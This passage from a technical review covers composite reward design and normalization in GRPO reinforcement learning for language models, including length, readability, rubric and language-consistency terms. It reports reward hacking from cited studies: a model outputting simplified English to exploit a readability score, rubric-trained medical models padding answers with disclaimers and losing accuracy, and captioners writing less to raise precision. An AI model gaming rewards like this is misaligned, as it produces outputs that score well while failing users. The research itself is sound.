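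The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists safeguards developers have added for this reason. Light-R1, a reasoning model, limits the reward for shortness to prevent a "length collapse" early in training, and Short-RL turns off the length penalty when accuracy in the batch drops. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that applying the length reward to wrong answers as well as right ones lowered accuracy and made answers longer.

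*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, instead attributes the loss of accuracy to poor optimization, specifically biased advantages, a collapse in the variety of sampled answers, and rewards that are too sparse. It uses a blunt length penalty that cuts off any answer that runs too long. Its training method normalizes rewards across the whole batch, allows larger increases in the probability of good answers, and uses dynamic sampling. This method cut length by over 70% and was more accurate than all earlier baselines.

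The recipe beats earlier methods but doesn't seem to preserve accuracy in every case, since the researchers also offer a way to merge the trained model with the original that "preserves baseline accuracy". Liu and colleagues, an overlapping team, used dynamic sampling and the larger increases in their mathematics runs, and GRPO still lost 5 to 9 points on AIME. With per-term normalization, which they combine with normalization across the batch, the loss was between 0.4 and 7 points. Better optimization therefore seems to reduce the loss but doesn't always remove it.

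Shorter answers can also be more accurate. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained three models in two task domains, using several methods of controlling length at several strengths each. The accuracy of a single sampled answer didn't rise steadily with length. Longer reasoning made the model's most common answer right more often, but it also made individual samples vary more around that answer. This could be one reason most accuracy scores rose in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The best penalty strength differed between methods and between models, so a developer can't copy a coefficient from someone else's run.

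### Readability in translation

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about three billion parameters to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese. One reward term was BLEURT, a learned score for how closely a translation matches a human reference. The other was jReadability, a formula that scores how easy a Japanese text is to read. They also trained two of the models to translate into Chinese, with a different readability score. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's, based on both accuracy and readability.

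| Language and model | BLEURT, before and after GRPO | Readability, before and after GRPO | Judge preferred GRPO over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 0.66, 0.62 | 0.70, 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 0.67, 0.65 | 0.66, 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Japanese, Llama | 0.65, 0.60 | 0.67, 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 0.73, 0.71 | −2.73, −3.20 | 53.9% |
| Chinese, Llama | 0.69, 0.62 | −2.44, −2.98 | 33.2% |

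The Chinese score measures difficulty, so lower is better. Readability improved and accuracy fell in all five runs. For Sarashina, a model specialized in Japanese, Ichihara and colleagues also ran GRPO on BLEURT alone, which reached 0.70. Adding the readability term therefore lowered BLEURT by 0.08, twice the drop measured from the untrained model. The judge still preferred the trained Sarashina, so a fall in the accuracy term didn't always make the translations worse overall.

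Llama's readability score rose because of a flaw in the formula, which penalizes difficult Japanese words and therefore gives no penalty to a text with no Japanese in it. In one example from Ichihara and colleagues, Llama still translated the input sentence into Japanese after a tenth of the training steps, with a readability of 0.33 and a BLEURT score of 0.69. After a third of the steps, it wrote "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", a simpler English version of the English input. Readability rose to 0.99, while BLEURT, the accuracy term, fell only to 0.57 even though the output was no longer a translation.

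In the Chinese runs, the untrained Llama failed to write Chinese for 14.7% of the 851 test sentences, and after GRPO it failed for 68.7%. The starting rate means that the shortcut was already in the samples when training began. If every prompt had the same rate, about 72% of groups of eight would have contained at least one answer that wasn't in Chinese. Like stopping early, not translating is a single habit that works on every prompt.

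According to the spread theorem, the damage would come from the larger within-group spread of the readability score, which Ichihara and colleagues found for all three models in Japanese. They give the spreads only as curves, so it is hard to tell how large the difference was or whether it predicts the size of the damage. They do attribute Llama's stronger overfitting to its larger spread in readability.

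Dropping the division by the standard deviation gave mixed results. In Japanese, it reduced the damage on every model, and Sarashina improved on both terms. In Chinese, Llama wrote 70.7% of its outputs in another language, slightly more than under GRPO. The scale of the rewards may explain the difference. Without the division, larger reward differences produce larger updates, and the Japanese scores run roughly from 0 to 1 while the Chinese score seems to cover a wider range. The Japanese runs without the division may therefore have moved towards the same outcome more slowly.

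Ichihara and colleagues closed the loophole by giving any output not in Chinese a penalty score of 10, which helped more than removing the division. Under GRPO, the share of such outputs fell to 1.2%, BLEURT ended slightly above the untrained model's score, and the judge preferred the trained model 71.5% of the time. The readability term still had the larger spread, so much of the original damage came from what that term measured rather than from its spread.

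They also report two language pairs with no such effect. On German to English, GRPO and per-term normalization both scored 0.76 on BLEURT and 0.72 on readability. On Russian to English, their BLEURT scores were the same and their readability scores differed by 0.02. These null results are hard to interpret because the table gives no scores for the untrained models and labels the readability score as jReadability, a Japanese measure, although the output is English.

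In another experiment, they trained Qwen and Llama to follow general instructions, using a learned preference model and a length term that is highest when an answer is within 10% of a reference answer's length. GRPO raised Qwen's preference score from 5.55 to 5.81, but its length score fell from 0.42 to 0.36. Without the division, the preference score rose further, to 6.24, and the length score fell to 0.34. Llama's scores followed the same pattern.

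The length check is exact and easy to satisfy, but its term can never exceed one point. The preference scores are much larger and probably vary more, and the preference model favours longer answers. Training can optimize a vague judgement before an exact check if the judgement has a larger scale and rewards something even easier, such as writing more.

### Rubrics and keyword-like terms

For questions without a single right answer, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a second model checks the answer against each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies, so a rubric is a composite reward with many yes-or-no terms. Some of these terms resemble keyword terms, because a criterion such as "discusses treatment options" mostly checks whether the answer mentions a subject.

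Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions, with 16 rollouts per question. GPT-OSS-120B, a strong open model, graded the responses. The researchers sorted the criteria by what the grader had to check, and measured how often the model satisfied them before and after training. They call criteria presence-based if they require something to appear, and absence-based if they require errors or unwanted content to be absent.

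| Kind of criterion | Share of total weight | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
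| Constraint (something to leave out) | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |

Disclaimers gained nearly three times as much as specific factual statements, which had six times the weight. Starting pass rates can't explain this, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.19 for disclaimers and 0.17 for factual statements. Disclaimers are probably easier to learn. Learning to advise seeing a doctor helps with almost any medical question, while learning a specific statement about plasma volume in pregnancy helps with one. Topic mentions, which had the smallest weight, had the second-largest gain, perhaps for the same reason.

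Presence-based criteria together rose by 14.9 points, while absence-based ones fell by 2.0. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers tended to satisfy more presence-based criteria, with a correlation of 0.53 across checkpoints of the same prompt, but length was unrelated to how many absence-based criteria were satisfied.

Three leading models rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric, and the overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Completeness improved from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The pattern was weaker on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41.

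Presence-based terms rose faster than accuracy in this experiment, probably in part because presence-based criteria held 90% of the total weight. Training that prioritized terms by weight would also have neglected errors and padding. The comparison between disclaimers and factual statements is better evidence that gains don't follow weights. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between rubric design and quality correlational. They trained each configuration once and used models as judges, though these judges agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

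Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run with a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, and checked the credits it gave for newly satisfied criteria. All three reference models rejected 39% of these credits at the start of training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the stronger grader kept most of its gain to the end. About a fifth of all the wrong credits from the two graders went to answers that were on the right topic but lacked the required claim, which means the grader scored a factual criterion as a keyword term.

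Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found nearly the same thing using the same model and data but a different grader. Scores on presence-based criteria rose by 15.0 points, while scores on absence-based criteria fell by 3.2. Answers became almost four times as long, and a judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers 3.1% of the time. The damage was milder on science questions, where the preference rate was 38.6%.

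In a second test of nominal weights, a language model raised the weights of all the absence-based criteria, and everything else stayed the same. The preference rate went from 3.1% to 8.5% on the medical questions and from 7.1% to 6.3% on HealthBench, and the answers were as long as before. Adding two general criteria, one against padding and one against false claims, did no better. The judge preferred those answers 4.3% of the time, and the model satisfied absence-based criteria less often than under the standard reward.

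The test isn't decisive, because Ryu and colleagues don't say how far they raised the weights. Absence-based criteria started with about 9% of the weight, and doubling each one would raise that to only 16%. A much larger increase might have worked. But as in the mathematics sweep, a moderate change in weights had very little effect on the outcome.

Adding a term for padding and errors helped. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentences and measured precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. They combined precision with the rubric score through a harmonic mean, which is high only when both are high. With equal weights, the judge preferred the trained model 68.0% of the time, and rubric coverage was 32.5%, compared with 35.7% under the standard reward.

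Ryu and colleagues also tried a plain average of precision and coverage, a composite reward with equal weights. Precision rose from 46.6% in the untrained model to 55.3%, but coverage rose only from 22.6% to 26.2%. They observe that under the average, higher precision made up for lower coverage during training. Coverage had risen by 13 points when it was the only term, so the model could learn it. It had been the easy term in the earlier runs, but it lagged when averaged with precision.

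## Training reports on language-consistency rewards

A language-consistency term rewards a model for reasoning and answering in the user's language. A program can check this almost instantly, as it can a format rule, but the term is not equally easy for every model to learn. In published training runs, some models satisfy it almost perfectly and others stop satisfying it entirely. The result depends on how often the model already uses the language and how well it reasons in it.

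### Why reasoning drifts into another language

Models trained without a reward for using a particular language often produce reasoning that users find hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with only correctness and format rewards. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training text, which was in several languages but mostly English and Chinese. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, describes early runs on math and code in which the model mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text still made sense, but Mistral didn't want users to see it.

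In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the drift. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math questions in ten languages with correctness and format terms but no language term. The prompt named a random language for four of the five rollouts per question and left the fifth free. When free to choose, the model answered Thai questions in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41% before training. After one pass through the data, 82% of these answers were in Chinese, and after three passes, 99.7% were in English. Answers to Bengali questions similarly shifted to Chinese and then to English.

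A correctness term can cause this drift even though it doesn't score language. As with format in the tool-calling runs, how strongly training favors or disfavors the user's language depends on how accurate the answers in that language are compared with the others in their group. If English answers are right slightly more often, the user's language becomes rarer on every prompt, because the model's choice of language is a single habit shared across prompts.

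The accuracy gap may not be the whole explanation. Before training, Wu and colleagues' model scored higher on average when told to answer in Chinese than in English, yet it ended up using English. They suspect an imbalance in the model's original training data or in how it splits text into tokens.

### Scoring the language

DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a chain of thought with a few words in another language still scores close to 1.

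Mistral removes formulas and code, runs a language classifier on the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and gives a bonus only if all three match. *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) requires a detection program to find only the user's language in both the reasoning and the answer. *R3S* (2026) applies a similar check and gives no reward at all to a response that fails it.

*FEVO* (2025), which trains models for finance, measures the shares of Chinese and English tokens in a response and subtracts 0.5 if neither reaches a threshold. A response can pass in either language, so this term discourages mixing languages but doesn't require the model to use the user's language.

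A reward based on the share of text in the correct language can differ between answers that are mostly in the wrong language, so training can improve them gradually, whereas a yes-or-no check gives all of those answers the same score.

### What DeepSeek and Mistral report

DeepSeek added its language term when it trained DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The term is

$$\text{Reward}_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

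and DeepSeek adds it directly to the rest of the reward. In a later training stage, the total is the sum of a reasoning reward, a general reward and the language reward. The reasoning reward is correctness plus format with equal weights, and the general reward comes mostly from learned models of helpfulness and safety. The sum has no coefficients, so the nominal weight on language is 1. If a correct answer earns one point, reasoning entirely in the wrong language costs as much as getting the answer wrong.

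DeepSeek used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question, dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. When the other reward terms are equal across a group, a few stray words in the wrong language therefore affect training as much as a large difference in reward would.

In the paper, which later appeared in *Nature*, DeepSeek compared training with and without the language-consistency reward and reported that the reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance". DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer the more readable output. Comparing the finished model with R1-Zero can't isolate the size of the loss, because the finished model also had supervised training that R1-Zero never had.

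Mistral's more elaborate reward gives 0 to a response that breaks the required layout, and grading stops there. Following the layout earns 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. A length penalty subtracts up to 0.1 as the response approaches the maximum length. A matching language adds 0.1, whether or not the answer is correct. Without the length penalty, the four well-formatted outcomes score as follows.

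| | User's language | Another language |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and instructed the model in the system prompt to use the language of the task. It subtracted each group's mean reward but divided by the standard deviation of a whole minibatch of thousands of rollouts. Because all groups in a minibatch share this divisor, the language bonus stays one-ninth the size of the correctness reward even when a group has no correct answers.

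Mistral compared this method with group normalization and with no normalization, and found no significant difference in test performance or in how quickly responses lengthened. The comparison didn't cover language or format, so it doesn't show that the choice of normalization is harmless for the easy terms.

According to Mistral, the language bonus and the translated problems were enough to make the model follow the user's language with little mixing, "while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks". The report doesn't include a matching run without the bonus to support the performance claim. It gives accuracy on translated versions of the 2024 AIME, for which the model reasoned in the language of the question.

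| English | Spanish | French | German | Italian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.6% | 69.3% | 68.5% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 63.7% |

Mistral says that the constraint on reasoning language might explain the gap of 4.3 to 9.9 points, but that the model had a roughly similar gap before this training. This suggests that much of the gap didn't come from the language bonus. The evidence is weak, though, because the earlier model solved only 26.8% of the English questions, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

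### Apple's study of nine models

In *GRPO Beyond English*, a study from Apple, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models of one to eight billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families. They trained each model separately in eleven languages, including English, Chinese, Telugu and Swahili, and once on a mixture of all eleven. Each run took 500 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. A program generated the training data, which consisted of 62 kinds of puzzle in every language. It made a kind of puzzle harder when the model solved more than 70% of recent attempts at it.

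Each model could earn one point for a correct answer, half a point for format and half a point for reasoning language, but the two half points counted only if the answer was correct:

$$R = \text{correct} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{format} + 0.5 \times \text{language})$$

Dobler and colleagues chose this design after preliminary runs in low-resource languages, which have little training text, collapsed or overfitted to the format reward. They give no figures for these runs, but the failure fits the theory because a model that rarely solves a puzzle in Swahili produces many groups in which only format varies. Under the gated reward, a group with no correct answers gets all zeros and has no effect on the update. They also left out the division by the group's standard deviation.

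The language term had two versions, one that rewarded reasoning in the language of the prompt and one that rewarded reasoning in English. On the languages in training, 94.9% of rollouts used the training language with the native-language reward, and 90.7% used English with the English reward. When models trained in one language with the native-language reward were given prompts in other languages, they used the training language 51% of the time, the prompt's language 35% and English 9%. Models trained on all eleven languages consistently reasoned in the prompt's language, even for three languages that weren't in the training data.

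The 94.9% comes from a selected set of runs, because Dobler and colleagues used the native-language reward only where at least 2.5% of the model's reasoning was in the target language before training. The Qwen3 base models met this condition consistently. SmolLM3 and most of the Qwen3 models with further training met it only for Chinese, though the 8B Qwen3 also met it for German and Russian.

Checking the language of a text is equally simple for French and Telugu, but the language term is easy to optimize only if the model already produces the language, because a model that never does so never earns the reward. If 2.5% of answers are in the target language, and the rate is the same for every prompt, about 18% of groups of eight contain at least one such answer, or about 12 of the 64 groups in a step. With Apple's gating, an answer earns the language point only if it is also correct. If a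 third of the answers in the target language are correct, only about four groups per step contain one that earns the point.

Dobler and colleagues didn't test the native reward below the threshold, so the study doesn't show that 2.4% would fail. Enough initial support doesn't guarantee success either. In a few languages, Qwen3-4B-Base and the smallest Gemma model kept reasoning in the prompt's language despite the English reward.

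Where both rewards controlled the language, English reasoning scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model, in the languages used for training. The advantage was much larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese and German. On easy math, the smallest Gemma model gained over ten points more from the English reward in some languages. In Swahili, the native reward left that model worse than before training, while the English reward improved it. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration with a single random seed, so these individual results are less reliable than the averages.

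### A small bonus and a strict penalty

Zhang and colleagues tested two rewards for language consistency on the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1, which usually reason in English or Chinese whatever the question's language. They trained the models on math questions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, using eight rollouts per question and GRPO with division by the standard deviation of each question's rewards. One reward, modelled on Mistral's, gave 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language. The other gave −1 to any response in the wrong language or format, even if its answer was correct. Responses that passed both checks earned 1 point for a correct answer and up to 1 more for intermediate results that matched those of a correct English solution.

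The two rewards can push training in opposite directions. Suppose a group of answers to a French question has seven correct ones in English and one wrong one in French. With the small bonus, the French answer scores 0.1 and the others 0.9, so its advantage is −2.65. With the strict penalty, the French answer scores 0 and the others −1, so its advantage is +2.65.

With the small bonus, the 1.5B model never answered entirely in the right language for any of the five training languages. Zhang and colleagues had first given the model supervised training on solutions in the right languages, after which it used the right language for about half of the French and Portuguese questions. Both shares fell to zero during reinforcement learning, so a lack of right-language answers at the start does not fully explain the failure.

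The weights can explain this result. Switching to English loses 0.1 in language reward and gains 0.9 times the increase in accuracy, so it raises the total reward if accuracy rises by more than 11 points. We can estimate the increase by comparing the correctness-only run with the run that used the strict penalty without the bonus for matching the English solution. The correctness-only run was more accurate by 11.2 points in Portuguese, 15.1 points in French, and more than that in the other three languages. English was therefore the better choice under the 0.9/0.1 reward in all five languages, though only barely in Portuguese.

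The 7B model behaved differently. The table shows its results on MMATH, a set of 374 math problems in several languages. The last two columns show both runs scored with the 0.9/0.1 formula.

| Language | Right language before RL | Right language, small bonus | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, small bonus | Average reward, correctness only | Average reward, small bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
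| Japanese | 13.7% | 91.2% | 66.1% | 47.0% | 0.595 | 0.514 |
| Korean | 0.6% | 0% | 65.2% | 66.9% | 0.587 | 0.602 |
| French | 30.6% | 99.5% | 65.7% | 57.9% | 0.591 | 0.621 |
| Portuguese | 21.5% | 99.1% | 66.8% | 61.5% | 0.601 | 0.652 |
| Thai | 4.1% | 90.2% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 0.592 | 0.540 |

In French and Portuguese, the model lost some accuracy but earned a larger total reward, which is consistent with the weights. In Japanese and Thai, it lost so much accuracy that its total reward was lower than that of the correctness-only run. The tenth of a point for language therefore influenced the model more than its nominal weight justified. Group normalization could explain this, because it can cancel a small nominal weight. This remains a conjecture, since the test questions differ from the training questions, and Zhang and colleagues chose the best-performing checkpoint between steps 320 and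 435.

The figures in the second column come from the model after its supervised stage. Zhang and colleagues don't explicitly say that the small-bonus run started from this model, but their correctness-only run has the same scores as an ablation that seems to have kept the supervised stage. If the small-bonus run did start from this model, the results fit Apple's rule. Korean, at 0.6%, was the only language below 2.5% and the only one the model failed to learn.

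The strict penalty overcame this limit, raising the 1.5B model's Korean consistency on the test from 0% to 98%. This may be partly because Zhang and colleagues chose training questions that the model had answered correctly in the right language at least once in eight tries. But Korean consistency also reached nearly 100% without this selection, so the model probably learned from French and Portuguese to match the question's language in general. Consistency also rose to 99% in Spanish and Vietnamese, which weren't training languages, though it reached only 33% in Arabic. Apple's threshold may therefore matter most when training uses one language at a time.

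Zhang and colleagues say that their method "almost overcomes" the trade-off between language and accuracy. After two rounds of training, the 7B model answered 61.7% of questions correctly in the right language, compared with an accuracy of 58.6% in any language before training. But one round of training on correctness alone reached 65.9%, about four points higher. For the 1.5B model, the gap was about seven points.

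### Where the accuracy cost comes from

The reported costs disagree partly because each paper measures something different.

| Source | Comparison | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | With and without the language term | "Slight" loss |
| Magistral | Translated against English questions, same model | 4.3 to 9.9 points lower |
| Dobler and colleagues | Native-language against English reward | 1.3 to 4.1 points lower |
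| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | Small bonus against correctness only | 9.3 points lower |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1.5B | Strict penalty, without the bonus for matching English, against correctness only | 18.3 points lower |
| Wu and colleagues | Rollouts in many languages against English only | 1.7 to 2.5 points higher |

Wu and colleagues' gain doesn't contradict the losses, because they let the model choose its language on the test, where it mostly reasoned in English. They used several languages only during training, to produce more varied solutions. Their result shows that exploring in other languages can help a model reason, but it doesn't show whether the model reasons as well in Thai as in English.

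Apple's small gap is harder to reconcile with the large one Zhang and colleagues reported. The 2.5% rule removed many of the model-language pairs in which native reasoning was probably weakest, and these resemble the pairs Zhang and colleagues trained. The tasks also differ, since Apple averaged over generated puzzles and math questions, while MMATH includes competition problems.

A language-consistency term could lower accuracy by competing with the correctness term for influence over the updates, even if the language of the reasoning didn't change. It could also lower accuracy by moving the reasoning into a language in which the model is weaker.

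Most of the evidence points to weaker reasoning. In Zhang and colleagues' 7B run with the small bonus, accuracy fell by 5 to 19 points in the four languages the model adopted and rose slightly in Korean, which it did not adopt. Outside the training data, accuracy fell by 13 points in Vietnamese, where the model used the right language 82% of the time, but by only 2 points in Arabic, where it did so 2% of the time. When Apple's English rewards failed and a model kept reasoning in the prompt's language, its scores were close to those of the native-language run.

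Competition may still have a small effect. The 1.5B model lost 3.2 points under the small bonus, even though it ended with no answers in the right language. Only one run is reported for each reward, so that difference could also be chance.

A second round of training raised the 1.5B model's accuracy in the training languages from 35.6% to 42.7%, and the model still kept to the right language. Some of the accuracy lost by reasoning in a required language may therefore come from too little practice in it, and further training could reduce that loss.

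None of these designs fully separates the effect of the reasoning language from the effect of competition between reward terms. Apple's two groups of runs both carry a language term of the same size, so comparing them isolates the effect of the language but can't show how much the term itself lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues have a correctness-only run but no run that rewards English. Adding one would isolate the competition, because their model already moves to English under the correctness term, so any loss of accuracy would have to come from the extra term.

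## Trials of per-term normalization and adaptive weights

If GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation lets an easy term override its nominal weight, changing that division should change what the model learns. Several research teams have tried this. Most normalize each term separately before adding the terms together, and some also adjust the weights during training. Many of the comparisons change more than one thing, so they are weaker evidence about cause than their headline numbers suggest.

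### Normalizing each term before the sum

Liu and colleagues call their method GDPO, for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization. The trainer samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, as in GRPO, but keeps the terms' scores apart. For each term, it subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation on that term. It then multiplies by the nominal weights and adds:

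$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \bar r_k}{\sigma_k}$$

A term that gives the whole group the same score contributes nothing. Finally, the trainer subtracts the batch mean of these sums and divides by their batch standard deviation, which keeps the updates from growing as developers add terms. Each group's sums already average zero, so this last step only multiplies every advantage by the same number and does not change the terms' relative weights. Liu and colleagues report that runs without this step occasionally failed to converge.

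MO-GRPO, from Ichihara and colleagues, uses nearly the same rule, scaling each term by its own spread so that a term with widely scattered scores can't dominate the sum. According to He and colleagues, Ichihara's group developed the method independently. The MO-GRPO paper reports that it outperformed GRPO on translation from English into Japanese and Chinese.

Per-term normalization restores the effect of the nominal weights in groups where GRPO cancels it. For example, the reward may give correctness a weight of 0.9 and format a weight of 0.1. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and four are well formatted, GRPO gives advantages of ±1, while per-term normalization gives ±0.1 before the batch step. If all eight are well formatted and four are correct, GRPO again gives ±1, while per-term normalization gives ±0.9, so the advantages have the same 9:1 ratio as the weights.

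The table repeats the earlier calculation of the average push on each term, using groups of eight and starting pass rates of 2% for correctness and 30% for format. Each entry is the push on format divided by the push on correctness.

| Weights (correctness/format) | No division | GRPO | Per-term normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 | 10.7 | about 13 | 8.2 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.99/0.01 | 0.11 | 7.0 | 0.08 |

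Per-term normalization should therefore make a large difference when the weights are unequal but only a modest one when they are equal. With equal weights, format should still improve first by a wide margin. This fits the equally weighted mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, where the length reward reached its maximum early under both rules.

The method doesn't follow the nominal weights exactly, because a term's effective weight is $w_k/\sigma_k$, which depends on how evenly the term splits the group. In a group with one correct answer and four well-formatted ones, the effective weights are 2.7 for correctness and 0.2 for format, a ratio of about 14:1 rather than 9:1. Olaleye and colleagues point out that for yes-or-no terms in groups of four, the standard deviation can only be 0.50 or 0.58 when it isn't zero. The distortion is therefore mild for such terms, but it can be severe for continuous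 scores.

### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first tested their method on the tool-calling task in which format came last. They trained two small Qwen models five times each, with equal weights on the two terms.

| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, per-term | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, per-term | 40.87% | 82.23% |

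Both terms improved on both models. Correctness also rose faster early in training, but the step at which the format score began to rise sharply varied more between runs than under GRPO.

The arithmetic of per-term normalization helps explain why the format term survived. Without any division, the format term fell to zero on the 1.5B model, possibly because correctness spanned six points and format only one. Per-term normalization gives both terms the same spread, whatever range the developer chose. Olaleye and colleagues give a normalized term's covariance with the weighted sum as its own weight plus each other term's weight times the correlation between the two terms. With two equally weighted terms, the covariance is $1 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is their correlation in the group. This is never negative, so no group trains the model against either term. With three or more terms, the covariance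 can be negative, because several terms can be negatively correlated with the same one.

The gain in accuracy has been hard to reproduce. He et al. trained the same two models on the same data with the same settings, but tested them on a later version of the leaderboard. Olaleye et al. trained the 1.5B model on part of the leaderboard's data, held back some prompts for testing, and ran versions with two, three and four reward terms. Their accuracy score gives partial credit.

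| Source and set-up | GRPO | Per-term | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1.5B | 30.2 | 32.8 | +2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues, 3B | 39.2 | 40.9 | +1.7 |
| He and colleagues, 1.5B | 32.6 | 33.8 | +1.3 |
| He and colleagues, 3B | 36.3 | 35.6 | −0.7 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, two terms | 47.9 | 47.4 | −0.5 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, three terms | 39.7 | 44.6 | +4.9 |
| Olaleye and colleagues, four terms | 51.9 | 51.6 | −0.3 |

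The tests differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row. The largest gain is also the least certain. It is less than two standard errors, because GRPO's accuracy with three terms had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across seven runs, against 1.2 for per-term normalization. The smaller spread may mean that per-term normalization made training more reliable, which would matter to a developer who can do only one run.

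In Olaleye and colleagues' runs, the weighted reward averaged over training was the same under both rules with two terms, but per-term normalization raised it by 7% with three terms and 13% with four. It therefore increased the composite reward without reliably making the model better at the task.

### Code

The second trial used 24,000 programming problems to train DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps. The reward combined the share of test cases that the program passed with a length point that counted only if the program passed every test. Some runs added a third term, one point for code that compiled and ran without errors. This term was easy in the report's sense, since between half and three quarters of the untrained model's programs already ran without errors. The table gives the share of test cases passed on four sets of problems.

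| Test set | GRPO, two terms | Per-term, two terms | GRPO, three terms | Per-term, three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 63.2% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Taco | 45.1% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 45.1% |

With two terms, per-term normalization raised the pass rate by 1 to 3 points and changed the share of overlong answers by a point or less. With three terms, it barely changed the pass rate but improved the secondary terms, lowering the share of overlong answers by another 3 to 4 points and the share of programs with errors by another 1 to 2 points.

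After the third term was added, the pass rate under GRPO rose on three of the four sets, by one point on average, while under per-term normalization it fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. The differences are small, and Liu and colleagues don't comment on them, but they are what one would expect if each new equally weighted term reduced correctness's share of the update.

### Terms with continuous scores

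Normalization should matter most when the terms have different spreads for reasons unrelated to their importance, which is common with continuous scores from a second model. Two trials of this kind gave stronger results than the tool-calling runs.

In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter vision model to describe images, using a reward with three equally weighted terms. The first was precision, the share of a caption's claims that are true and refer to something a person could point at in the image. The second was how much of a reference caption the model's caption covered. The third was a judge's score for clear, fluent writing, which counted only if the caption's length was reasonable compared with the reference.

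They then replaced per-term normalization with GRPO's rule, which sums the reward terms before normalizing. Of the benchmarks in the table, DCScore measures whether a caption is correct and complete, CaptionQA measures whether it contains enough to answer questions about the image, and CapArena measures how often judges prefer it to other captions.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Caption length |
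|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Per-term normalization | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Summing first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

The model trained with GRPO's rule scored worse than the untrained model on all three benchmarks. This is the largest effect of normalization in any of these trials, and it is well outside the noise. What seems to be the same per-term configuration scored −12.0 on CapArena in one table and −19.0 in another, but that 7-point difference is much smaller than the effect of about 60 points.

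The short captions may explain the failure, since a caption can raise its precision by making fewer claims. When Ye and colleagues removed the length condition in a separate run, captions shrank to 81 tokens and DCScore fell to 39.0, and they suspect that the model was writing less to avoid mistakes. The model trained with the summed version may have done the same despite the length condition. Ye and colleagues instead attribute that version's failure to GRPO's difficulty in learning fine distinctions between rewards, and their results don't separate the two explanations.

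In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics without correct answers to check against. One reward was agreement, the share of the group's readable answers that match the rollout's own. The other was self-certainty, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. Agreement lies between 0 and 1, while the scale of self-certainty depends on the model's vocabulary size.

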